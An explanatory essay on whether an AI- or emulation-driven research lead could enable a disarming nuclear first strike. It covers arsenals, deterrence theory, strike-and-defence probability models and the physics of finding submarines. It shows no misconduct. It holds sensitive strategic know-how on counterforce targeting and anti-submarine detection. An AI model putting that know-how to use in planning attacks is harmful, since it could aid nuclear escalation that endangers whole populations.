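# Whether accelerated research could undermine nuclear deterrence and enable a disarming first strike

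## Emulation-based research and the forces that guarantee retaliation

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which a program, called an emulation, reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's mental work. A state that could emulate its best scientists could copy the emulations like any other file and, given fast enough computers, run them faster than a human brain. Its research would then move faster than its rivals', perhaps by a wide margin. A state could also gain such a research lead from other kinds of AI.

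Nuclear weapons limit what a state can do with most kinds of superiority, because a rival that can destroy cities in retaliation is dangerous to attack, even if it is poor or technologically backward. A large enough research lead might remove that limit if it produced weapons and sensors that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they fire, or stop whatever survives. Hardly anyone has written about emulations and nuclear forces together. Most of the relevant debate is about AI in general, and its conclusions apply only partly to emulations.

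### How emulations would multiply research

Suppose a state owns enough computers to run 10,000 emulations at human speed. A human researcher works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, while a computer can run for all 8,760. If every copy works round the clock, the state gets about 44,000 researcher-years of work each year. It could instead run 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, provided the hardware can run a single brain that fast. The total work is the same, but each copy could finish in under three months what would take a human researcher ten years.

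More generally, if *N* is the number of copies, *s* their speed relative to a human, *C* the state's total computing power and *c* the computing power that one emulation needs at human speed, then *N* × *s* cannot exceed *C*/*c*. At that limit, running more copies means running them more slowly, and only more hardware or more efficient software can raise the limit. Nobody knows *c*, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation would need.

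*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), a short paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to keep emulations working round the clock despite fatigue. Operators would save an emulation's state when it is rested and concentrating well, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it has finished. For longer work, they would let a copy learn the material, save it again, and start new copies from that state for the subtasks. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

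Training offers a larger and more lasting gain. The operators could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next round. Much of this depends on emulations that accept their own deletion, and Shulman spends a good part of his paper arguing that competition would favour those that do.

Even so, the figure of 44,000 researcher-years is generous. Copies of one scientist share that scientist's blind spots, so 10,000 of them would contribute less than 10,000 different experts. Much weapons research also depends on steps that do not speed up when the researchers do, such as building a sensor and testing it at sea.

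### How far off a human emulation is

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. The largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google and the Janelia research campus published the map in September 2026. A 2024 map of a female fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

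Apart from the brain's size, emulation is difficult because a wiring map omits the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. It records only which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. People who build simulations guess the missing values, take them from the literature or fit them to data. Mineault (2026) explained these gaps in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", after a wave of online demonstrations had persuaded some people otherwise.

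Partial models work better than one might expect. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a report for China Science Daily, 许 (2026) described a model from that November's Society for Neuroscience meeting. Its builders connected the fly's wiring map to a digital body, linking each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it and thousands of bristles to the neurons that sense them. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain fired in a pattern like the one in live flies.

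Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy, though. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring map of a roundworm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked much like a fly. The skill evidently came from the training, since a worm has no legs. A state that believed it had emulated a physicist could be misled in the same way by a program that talks like the physicist but is bad at physics.

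The fly work also calls for caution because fly brains are much alike, and Mineault points out that their function depends more on wiring and less on learning than that of the mammalian cortex. A scientist's expertise is learned, so the fly models are least informative about the abilities that a research lead would need.

Shulman wrote in 2010 that emulation might be feasible by mid-century, citing a 2008 roadmap by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The fly results do not rule that out, but other kinds of AI now look much more likely to give some state a research lead first.

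### What changes if the researchers are emulations

Much of the nuclear question is the same whether a research lead comes from emulations or from other AI. Developers can copy and speed up both, and a submarine detector works equally well whoever designed it. Arguments based on the physics of oceans or missiles therefore apply to emulations unchanged, but arguments about the researchers themselves need more care.

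An emulation would start with one person's abilities, including the know-how that an experienced sonar engineer or warhead designer has never written down. Other AI may lack some of these abilities but have skills no human has. Emulations therefore seem more likely than other AI to repeat, at great speed, the kind of work that large human research programmes have already done, but less likely to produce results that no number of human experts could reach.

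Emulations would also probably depend more on hardware than other AI would. Designers of other AI can look for ways to reach the same answer with less computation, whereas an emulation has to reproduce what a brain does in whatever detail that turns out to require. A lead built on emulations would depend on large computing centres, which a rival could count, sabotage or, in a war, bomb.

Emulations differ most in their loyalty. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives. Shulman suggested that a government could test copies exhaustively, stage situations to tempt them and inspect their software directly, then use each working copy only briefly so that its values had no time to drift. The Manhattan Project unknowingly employed Soviet informants. A secret weapons programme staffed by copies of a few vetted people would give spies fewer openings, which matters a great deal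 if the rival must not learn what is coming. Developers can also test other kinds of AI, but those are not copied from someone whose colleagues have known them for thirty years.

A state could store backups of its emulated researchers in many places and restore them after an attack, but it could do the same with other AI. Backups also would not save the computing centres, the power stations or the living population. They would reduce the damage from retaliation mainly for a society made up largely of emulations, a case Shulman explored with an imagined contest between two powers.

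### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, either by making the action look too difficult or too uncertain, or by threatening a penalty that would outweigh the gain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained nuclear deterrence in an interview about AI with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Their definitions are the standard ones.

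A first strike is a nuclear attack on a rival that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons. A second strike is the rival's retaliation after absorbing that attack. The second-strike force is the weapons that can still be used to retaliate, and the people and networks that direct them. As long as this force can do unacceptable damage, meaning enough to dissuade that particular attacker, a first strike is "suicidal", in Lalwani's word.

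Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities and industry. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. It need not destroy every weapon. Strategists call an attack that does a "splendid first strike".

Lalwani gave three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which requires locating all of them, including submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the command and communication networks, so that no order to retaliate reaches the forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the threat of retaliation stops being credible.

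States protect their nuclear weapons by basing them in different ways. Some land-based missiles sit in silos under concrete and steel, but they cannot move and an enemy can learn where they are. Others ride on mobile launchers, vehicles that fire the missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Ballistic missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by staying hidden underwater. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back if the alarm proves false, but they are easy targets on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian bombers in 2025, leaving about 60 of a fleet of 67.

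A state with land-based missiles, submarines and bombers has a nuclear triad, and an attacker has to defeat all three at once. The United States and Russia have had triads for decades. China displayed a complete one for the first time at a parade in September 2025, the German broadcaster DW reported.

### Present arsenals

The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain have the five largest nuclear arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates them as follows for January 2026.

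| State | Launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles | Missile submarines (most missiles they can carry) | Aircraft | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14 (280) | 65 bombers | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 324, silo and mobile | 13 (208) | 60 bombers | 1,796 | 4,400 |
| China | 475, silo and mobile | 6 (72) | 20 bombers | 34 | 620 |
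| France | none | 4 (64) | 50 fighters | 280 | 290 |
| Britain | none | 4 (64) | none | 120 | 225 |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest of the stockpile is in storage. The table leaves out shorter-range delivery systems, including 300 Chinese launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26 missile, about a third of which have a nuclear role.

These numbers are all estimates, and such estimates are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Britain and France no longer publish the size of their stockpiles. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated by the Federation of American Scientists) gives the same stockpiles for 2026. The same analysts lead both efforts, so the match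 is not independent confirmation.

China is the least certain case. The US Department of Defense said in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the number in the hundreds.

Britain keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. Patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s but have recently lasted 150 to 200, because upgrade delays have kept the other boats out of service. The United States and France also keep submarines at sea continuously. Kristensen and Korda describe China's patrols as near-continuous, and US officials have told them privately that the boats may carry nuclear warheads. Russia's pattern is harder to establish from public sources.

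Russia and China both use mobile launchers. Russia's Topol-M and Yars missiles, which account for 272 of its 324 launchers, come in silo and mobile versions. About 132 of China's 475 launchers are mobile. The United States has no mobile launchers. Winter-Levy attributed this to politics, saying Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

Given these differences, an attacker would need different breakthroughs against different rivals. Against Britain, the hard part on an ordinary day is finding one submarine. Russia has roughly 890 deployed warheads on land-based missiles and 700 on submarines, so success against either group alone would achieve little.

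China assigns about four fifths of its warheads to land-based missiles but stores most of those warheads separately from their launchers. A surprise attack on the storage sites might therefore destroy far more of the arsenal than an attack during a crisis, after China had moved the warheads to their launchers. This weakness may be shrinking, since China has begun to keep some units at higher readiness.

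Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them American or Russian, are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. These missiles can be launched on warning, meaning in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons land. Even an attacker able to hit every silo would therefore have to do so before the missiles launch.

### The argument in five premises

In one clause of his 2010 paper, Shulman suggests that a research lead could overcome all this. He writes that a sufficiently large economic or technological lead "could enable a leading power to disarm ...", but he does not explain how the disarming would work. He was discussing national regulation. He expected that emulations might let an economy double within weeks, so a country that restricted them could soon fall hopelessly behind one that did not.

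A year earlier, Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) had compared controlling human-level software, including emulations, with controlling nuclear weapons. Some writers wanted regulation to slow the development of such software. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat regulation, and some cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examines where that comparison fails. One clear difference is that every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which come from industrial plants, whereas an emulation, once it exists, is a file. A treaty to prevent a research lead would therefore be hard to verify.

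*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. In the terms used above, a small *C* means few copies at low speed, and a lead that grows slowly enough for rivals to react. If scanning and neuroscience are instead the last problems to be solved, the first working emulation could be copied into a large workforce of researchers almost at once. Computing power has grown enormously since 2014 and human emulation has not arrived, so by this reasoning the danger has increased.

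They also tied the risk to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing power is easy to steal. Theft can narrow a research lead if a rival steals the emulations, or widen it very quickly if the leader can seize other people's computers.

Spelled out for nuclear forces, the argument has five premises:

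1. The research lead yields new military systems.
2. These systems can find, destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons.
3. The rival cannot adapt in time.
4. The leading state's rulers trust the result enough to attack, or to threaten an attack.
5. The rival then has to yield.

If all five held against every nuclear-armed rival, the leading state would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to impose its will on all of them. It would not be enough for all five to hold against one rival, and an attack on one would warn the rest.

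A bigger lead makes the first three premises more plausible together, since faster research means better systems and less time for the rival to respond. It adds much less to the plausibility of the fourth, because no amount of research lets a government rehearse the attack against the real enemy. A threat can make the rival yield without a fight only if the rival believes that its forces are vulnerable, and it may also learn what to fix from any evidence good enough to convince it.

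The argument depends heavily on what "nearly all" means in the second premise. Suppose an attack destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, leaving about 90. If Russia fired them all and a missile defence stopped nine in ten, nine would still explode on the attacker's territory. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why strikes and defences should be assessed together. A defence that a full Russian attack would overwhelm might still stop most of the warheads left after a first strike.

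## How few surviving weapons are enough to deter

The best measure of a first strike is the retaliation that would follow, both the average number of warheads that would arrive and the probability that none would. Strategists have never agreed on how much retaliation an attacker would accept.

In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), the political scientist Daryl Press argues that disarming a nuclear power is hard because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic, and easy to deliver, since missile defences let some through.

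### Survivors and arrivals

Let *N* now stand for the number of weapons the victim has. Suppose the attack destroys each one with probability *k*, and the attacker's defences intercept each survivor with probability *d*. On average, *N*(1 − *k*) weapons survive and *N*(1 − *k*)(1 − *d*) arrive. If each weapon's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is [1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*)] raised to the power *N*.

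If a country has 300 missiles with one warhead each, an attack with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile (*k* = 0.95) leaves 15 on average, and a defence with an 80 per cent chance of intercepting each survivor (*d* = 0.8) lets an average of three through. If exactly 15 survive, the chance of stopping them all is 0.8 to the 15th power, or about 3.5 per cent. Allowing for variation in the number of survivors raises that chance to 4.9 per cent. The attacker therefore still has a 95 per cent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion, assuming that the victim fires everything it has left and the warheads work.

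Other values of *k* and *d* give these results for the same 300 missiles:

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average survivors | Average arrivals | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 15 | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | 15 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 99% | none | 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 80% | 3 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 95% | 3 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 94% |

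Strikes and defences can substitute for each other. Destroying 99 per cent of the missiles with no defence lets 1 per cent through, as does destroying 95 per cent and intercepting 80 per cent of the rest. For a 95 per cent chance that no missile gets through, the attacker's strike and defences together would have to stop all but about one missile in 6,000.

The requirement falls steeply if the attacker can tolerate a few explosions. In the first row of the table, the chance that no more than five warheads arrive is about 92 per cent. An attack that would almost certainly fail for a government unwilling to lose a single city would therefore probably succeed for one that could accept losing five.

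American planners faced a similar choice of standard in the 1990s, when they wanted 95 per cent confidence that a national missile defence would destroy 95 per cent of an attack. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, interpreted this as a 95 per cent chance that no more than one of 20 warheads would get through. To meet that standard, the defence had to stop each warhead with a probability of about 98 per cent, and even then the chance of stopping all 20 was only 67 per cent.

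Submarines make the attacker's position much worse, because all the warheads on a boat survive or sink together. Suppose the victim also has one submarine at sea with 40 warheads, the load of a British boat on patrol. If the attacker misses it, eight warheads get through the same defence on average, and the chance of stopping all 40 is about 1 in 7,500. The attacker would expect to miss 40 missiles in a field of 800 silos. Perfecting the attack on the 300 silos would prevent three arrivals on average, fewer than the eight expected from a missed submarine.

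Averages can hide this. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking the submarine before it fires, the submarine adds only 0.8 to the average number of warheads that arrive, which looks small beside the three from the silos. But there is still a 10 per cent chance of about eight more explosions, so no improvement against the silos can raise the attacker's chance of escaping untouched much above 90 per cent.

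*N* may be larger than it looks. Russia's military stockpile is more than twice the number of warheads it has deployed. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, also points out that a victim need not retaliate at once or by missile. It could take a warhead out of storage, or build a crude bomb from leftover material, and smuggle it in by boat months later. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Boyd cites an estimate that China had about 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for about 225 bombs.

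Boyd accepts that the attacker would search hard for such a bomb, and that the victim's surviving leaders might hold back for fear of losing their remaining cities. Delayed retaliation is therefore much less certain than a missile launch, but an attacker who has destroyed every launcher still cannot rule it out.

### When weapons fail together

The formula for the chance that none arrives unrealistically assumes that each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose instead that the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 missiles and a 5 per cent chance of failing completely because of a hidden flaw. Each missile still has a 95 per cent chance of being hit, and the average number of survivors is still 15.

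With the shared flaw, the chance of destroying all 300 missiles is 95 per cent, compared with about one in five million if each missile's fate were independent. Independent failures would hardly ever leave more than 30 missiles, but if a strike relying on the shared flaw fails, all 300 survive. A defence that stops four in five would then let 60 through. Assuming independence therefore makes both a perfect strike and a total failure look much less likely than they might be.

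A breakthrough in sensing is the most plausible way for a whole force to become vulnerable at once. If an attacker had even odds of finding each of China's six missile submarines, and the searches were independent, the chance of finding all six would be less than 2 per cent. If every search relied on the same new detection method, and that method had even odds of working, the chance would be 50 per cent. Press describes submarines as "fail-deadly" because technical and operational advances could turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most exposed without the owner noticing. A large research lead would make such surprises more likely.

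The attacker's missile defence is also vulnerable to shared failures. Wilkening's model separates the chance that an interceptor hits from the chance of a failure that affects every shot at a warhead, such as the sensors mistaking it for a decoy. If four interceptors each have an 80 per cent chance of hitting, at least one will hit 99.8 per cent of the time. Adding a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the warhead for a decoy lowers that figure to just under 95 per cent, and firing more interceptors cannot raise it above 95 per cent. If the enemy's decoys fool the sensors every time, the whole defence fails.

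Weapons designed by emulations might be especially prone to this, because copies share blind spots, which could affect the sensors, the missiles and the tests. A government could reduce the danger by having emulations of very different people, or other kinds of AI, check the work. But if its planners still saw a one in ten chance of a flaw that would wreck the attack, they could not put the chance of a clean result above 90 per cent, however high their estimates of *k* and *d* were.

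A country can best protect itself against a failure that affects all its weapons at once by keeping different kinds of forces, which is why Press recommends having both mobile and hardened ones. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of eliminating each of three forces would have only a 73 per cent chance of eliminating all three. A research lead might reduce this protection, since better analysis of sensor data could help the attacker find both submarines and mobile launchers.

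### Four views of what deters

In a 2020 book, Press and the political scientist Keir Lieber set out four views of what deters. *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021), a critical review with the same title as the book, lists these views and the years in which, by Lieber and Press's account, the Soviet arsenal met each standard.

| View | How likely retaliation must be | How large it must be | Soviet arsenal, as Lieber and Press date it |
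|---|---|---|---|
| Existential deterrence | Merely possible | Any nuclear retaliation | 1950–1955 |
| Minimum deterrence | Plausible | A few weapons | 1956–1960 |
| Assured retaliation | Nearly certain | A few weapons | 1962–1964 |
| Assured destruction | Nearly certain | Enough to destroy the attacker's society | From 1965 |

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, introduced the idea of existential deterrence. He thought any decision likely to bring one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities would be "recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Bundy assumed that both sides had forces that could survive an attack. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later dropped that assumption and argued that the mere existence of nuclear forces makes states more careful.

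Press groups Bundy with the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Richard Ned Lebow as optimists because all three thought even a vulnerable arsenal would deter. Avery Goldstein, whose work on the smaller nuclear powers comes closest to minimum deterrence, wrote that a nuclear state need only convince an aggressor that retaliation is possible. Some Asian strategists have also thought the threat of limited retaliation is enough. Boyd quotes the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, for whom "one bomb on one city is unacceptable", and the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang, who thought the ability to devastate one or two big American cities would make an attacker pause.

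Scholars disagree about how to classify China's nuclear strategy. Boyd counts China as a minimum deterrence state, while Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros describe its strategy as assured retaliation, which requires that a small number of weapons be able to survive a first strike.

Assured destruction was official American policy in the 1960s. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara declared in 1964 that the United States should threaten to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. McNamara's staff turned this into a requirement that bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. Even if every missile arrived, the 300-missile arsenal in the example above could meet that standard only if its warheads were larger than a megaton.

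Optimists argue that the losses from retaliation would far outweigh almost anything an attacker could gain. A 5 per cent chance of losing several cities is a reason not to attack unless the alternative is nearly as bad. Boyd points out that the United States has installed some 1,400 radiation detectors at its ports and paid to secure nuclear material around the world to prevent terrorists from setting off a single bomb. Boyd argues that a government that fears one bomb so much should not be willing to risk being hit by one in retaliation.

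Port scanners, though, show only that American leaders regard a nuclear explosion as terrible and will spend money to prevent one, not what they would risk to avoid losing a major war. The pessimists' main point is that deterrence has to hold even against an enraged or desperate enemy. Lieber and Press note that governments risked more than the loss of a city when they began both world wars. Boyd counters that the best examples of such recklessness are more than seventy years old.

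### What nuclear states have required

Governments have mostly taken the pessimistic view when planning their own forces. Press writes that the United States and the Soviet Union always based their postures on assured destruction, and that Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also seem to reject the optimistic view for themselves. China was the exception for decades but has been building a much stronger force.

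This supports the pessimists less than it seems to. Craig and Amadae object that a policy can last for decades without making strategic sense, citing the American refusal to recognise communist China. The 400-megaton standard was also partly a ceiling on spending. William Kaufmann, who worked on nuclear strategy for McNamara, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that assured destruction was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", which wanted many more weapons. The standard is therefore a poor guide to what would have frightened Moscow.

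Craig and Amadae also distinguish military planners from the politicians who have to decide. Throughout the Cold War, the American military planned to win a nuclear war. Yet during the Berlin and Cuban crises, the United States made major concessions to avoid one, even though it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

China's history is the most useful evidence about small arsenals, because for a long time its force fell short of the standards the superpowers set for themselves. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls what protected China "first strike uncertainty", the attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, and asks how much of this doubt is enough. A little was not enough to prevent threats, since the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. In Wu's account, Washington and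 Moscow credited China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed DF-3 intermediate-range missiles in the mid-1970s, and China's own leaders were not confident of it until the mid-1980s.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and concluded that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in each case. Neither power attacked, which is consistent with the optimists' view but does not prove it, since neither may have wanted to attack in those years. The 1969 crisis is better evidence of what deters because the Soviet Union had a motive to attack. It made threats but did not strike, though the prospect of a long land war with China may have restrained it as much as China's few bombs did.

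Wu argues that Goldstein is too confident that any uncertainty will deter an attack, and that Lieber and Press give uncertainty too little weight. *The End of MAD* (Lieber and Press, 2006) used a model of a nuclear attack to argue that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning that it could disarm Russia and China. Wu objects that Lieber and Press assumed perfect American intelligence about where the weapons were.

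The two sides are partly answering different questions. The optimists describe what deters an attacker, whereas a government planning its own forces wants to feel safe. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed a 95 per cent chance to feel reassured. If he was even roughly right, a state whose rival had a research lead would start to feel disarmed long before the rival felt safe enough to attack.

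### What a partial capability could buy

An attack that could not disarm a rival might still be worth preparing, because war may come anyway. In the earlier example of 300 missiles and a defence that stops four in five, an average of 60 warheads arrive if the rival fires first, but only three if the attacker does. A government that cared only about this average would do better to strike first once it thought the chance of a rival attack was above 5 per cent. A government that found one explosion as intolerable as sixty would wait until it thought a rival attack was about 95 per cent certain, because striking first would itself bring a 95 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

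Glaser and Fetter (2016) stress that *damage limitation*, planners' term for the aim of reducing the harm from a war, differs fundamentally from deterrence. Its advocates think it would help in a crisis. A leader who is losing a conventional war to the United States may use a nuclear weapon to force a stalemate. Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that strong counterforce weapons might persuade such a leader to accept a safe exit instead, and would give Washington better options if persuasion failed. They do not regard this as a solution, because many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy given time and motive.

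Rivals also react to partial capabilities. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, observes that a new technology could upset stability even if a state adopted it very imperfectly, because stability depends on perceptions. Chyba gives the example of a missile defence that Beijing thinks could intercept the few Chinese missiles left after an American strike. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that China might build more weapons or adopt launch on warning if its ability to retaliate came under pressure. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank that favours military restraint, interpreted China's subsequent build-up as an attempt to avoid being coerced, especially over Taiwan.

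Boyd doubts that a partial capability is much use for coercion. To threaten a first strike convincingly, a government has to seem willing to absorb the retaliation, and American presidents have for years described a single nuclear explosion as a catastrophe for the world. A rival that believed them could dismiss the threat even if it had very few weapons. In *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, D'Ambruoso (2023) also rejects the idea that new technology has made it safer to risk nuclear war, or conventional war between nuclear powers.

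The Cuban crisis partly supports Boyd, since Kennedy made concessions despite American nuclear superiority. But the Soviet Union gave up more by withdrawing its missiles from Cuba, and historians still disagree about how much the nuclear balance influenced the outcome. The bargaining value of a partial capability is therefore uncertain, and probably depends on whether the weaker side believes its rival would accept losing a few cities.

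## Finding ballistic missile submarines at sea

One missed submarine could retaliate with enough warheads to ruin an attack that succeeded everywhere else. Submarines in port are easy to find with satellite photographs, and a surprise attack in peacetime would catch many of them there. Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that the attacker would then have to find only a handful at sea.

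Finding even a few ballistic missile submarines at sea is very hard without *ocean transparency*, a condition in which a state can find submerged submarines and track them reliably over wide areas. Whether a research lead could produce ocean transparency depends partly on physical limits that research cannot change.

### Five tasks for every boat at once

An attacker must first detect a signal that might come from a submarine, then classify it by telling it apart from the signals of whales, fishing boats, merchant ships and friendly submarines. The attacker must then locate the submarine precisely enough to aim a weapon, track it until the moment of attack, and destroy it before it fires. Claims about new sensors often concern only detection.

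Tracking has to be continuous because submarines move. Suppose a hunter loses contact with a boat travelling at 5 knots. After an hour the boat may be anywhere within 9.3 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 270 square kilometres. After a day the area is about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England.

If one nuclear warhead exploding underwater could destroy any submarine within 5 kilometres (an illustrative figure), an attacker would need at least four warheads to cover the area a submarine could reach in the hour after it was located, and about 2,000 to cover the area it could reach in a day. In practice, the attacker needs a position less than about an hour old when the weapon arrives.

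The attacker also needs such a position for every boat at the same time. Sinking the boats one by one over weeks would warn the rival and give the remaining crews time to scatter or fire. If each of the five tasks succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking one boat but only a 60 per cent chance of sinking all five in a fleet of five.

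### Why submarine hunters rely on sound

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it creates currents and loses energy as heat. At 10 megahertz, the wave's strength falls by nearly two thirds every 8 centimetres. Satellite radars use much higher frequencies and penetrate about a centimetre at most. At 10 kilohertz, the same loss takes 2.5 metres, which is far enough for navies to send slow messages to submarines near the surface, but not to get an echo from a deep one.

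Blue-green light travels further, losing half its strength about every 15 metres in fairly clear ocean water. A laser pulse that goes down to a hull at 100 metres and back keeps about one part in 10,000 of its strength, not counting the light the hull absorbs. At 200 metres, it keeps about one part in 100 million.

Low-frequency sound can cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones (hydrophones) to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. Listening does not reveal the hunter, but it gives only the direction of the noise, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. It works even against a silent boat, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo.

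Engineers summarise passive sonar in an equation:

*signal-to-noise ratio = source level − propagation loss − background noise + processing gain*

The source level is the noise the submarine makes, and the propagation loss is how much that noise weakens on the way to the hunter. Processing gain is the improvement from combining many hydrophones and listening longer. All the terms are in decibels, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power and 20 is a factor of a hundred. The hunter detects the submarine if the result exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the hunter will accept.

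If the boat's source level is 120 decibels, the background noise is 70, the processing gain is 20 and the threshold is 10, the hunter can detect the boat with a propagation loss of up to 60 decibels. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions loses that much in 1 kilometre. Detecting the same boat at 10 kilometres would require making up another 20 decibels.

An active sonar pulse weakens on its way to the target, and the echo weakens on its way back, so doubling the sonar's range under the same conditions takes sixteen times the power.

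### What more research could change

A country controls how much noise its own submarines make. An attacker's research cannot make a rival's submarines louder, and they have been getting quieter. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, examines whether American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines can survive the next 20 years. He uses the accidental collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic in 2009 to illustrate how hard nuclear submarines are to detect, even from close by.

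According to Stefanick, American submarines are probably the quietest, the newest Russian ones may be almost as quiet, and China's are noisier but improving. Making a submarine quieter eventually stops being worthwhile because the ocean's background noise masks the sound that remains.

Physics fixes the propagation loss for a given path, but the loss varies a great deal from path to path. Off Hainan, the Chinese island, a small change of direction can alter it by 20 to 30 decibels. Research could therefore help a hunter choose where to put sensors, though a submarine's crew could use the same knowledge to choose where to hide. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away two American listening systems could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa. Stefanick reproduces their results:

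| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship, overall noise | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship, steady machine tones | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array, overall noise | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array, steady machine tones | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so even the large seabed array would not cover it alone. A submarine can also greatly shorten most of these ranges by slowing down.

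A navy searching for submarines cannot reduce the background noise in the ocean. In the Barents Sea, off northern Russia, this noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has increased. A defender can also add noise on purpose to mask its submarines.

Of the terms in the sonar equation, research can most directly improve processing gain, but the size of the array and the time available limit it. At 100 hertz, sound in water has a wavelength of 15 metres, so designers would place hydrophones about half a wavelength, or 7.5 metres, apart. A line of 100 hydrophones stretches 750 metres and gives a gain of about 20 decibels. Another 20 decibels would take 10,000 hydrophones in a line 75 kilometres long, and the ocean distorts sound too much for signals received that far apart to combine cleanly.

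Listening for longer is no easier, because detecting ordinary machinery noise that is 20 decibels fainter and has no steady tones takes about 10,000 times as long. Ten seconds of listening becomes 28 hours, in which a submarine moving at 5 knots travels more than 250 kilometres. A better algorithm can extract more of the information in a recording, but it cannot recover information that the recording does not contain.

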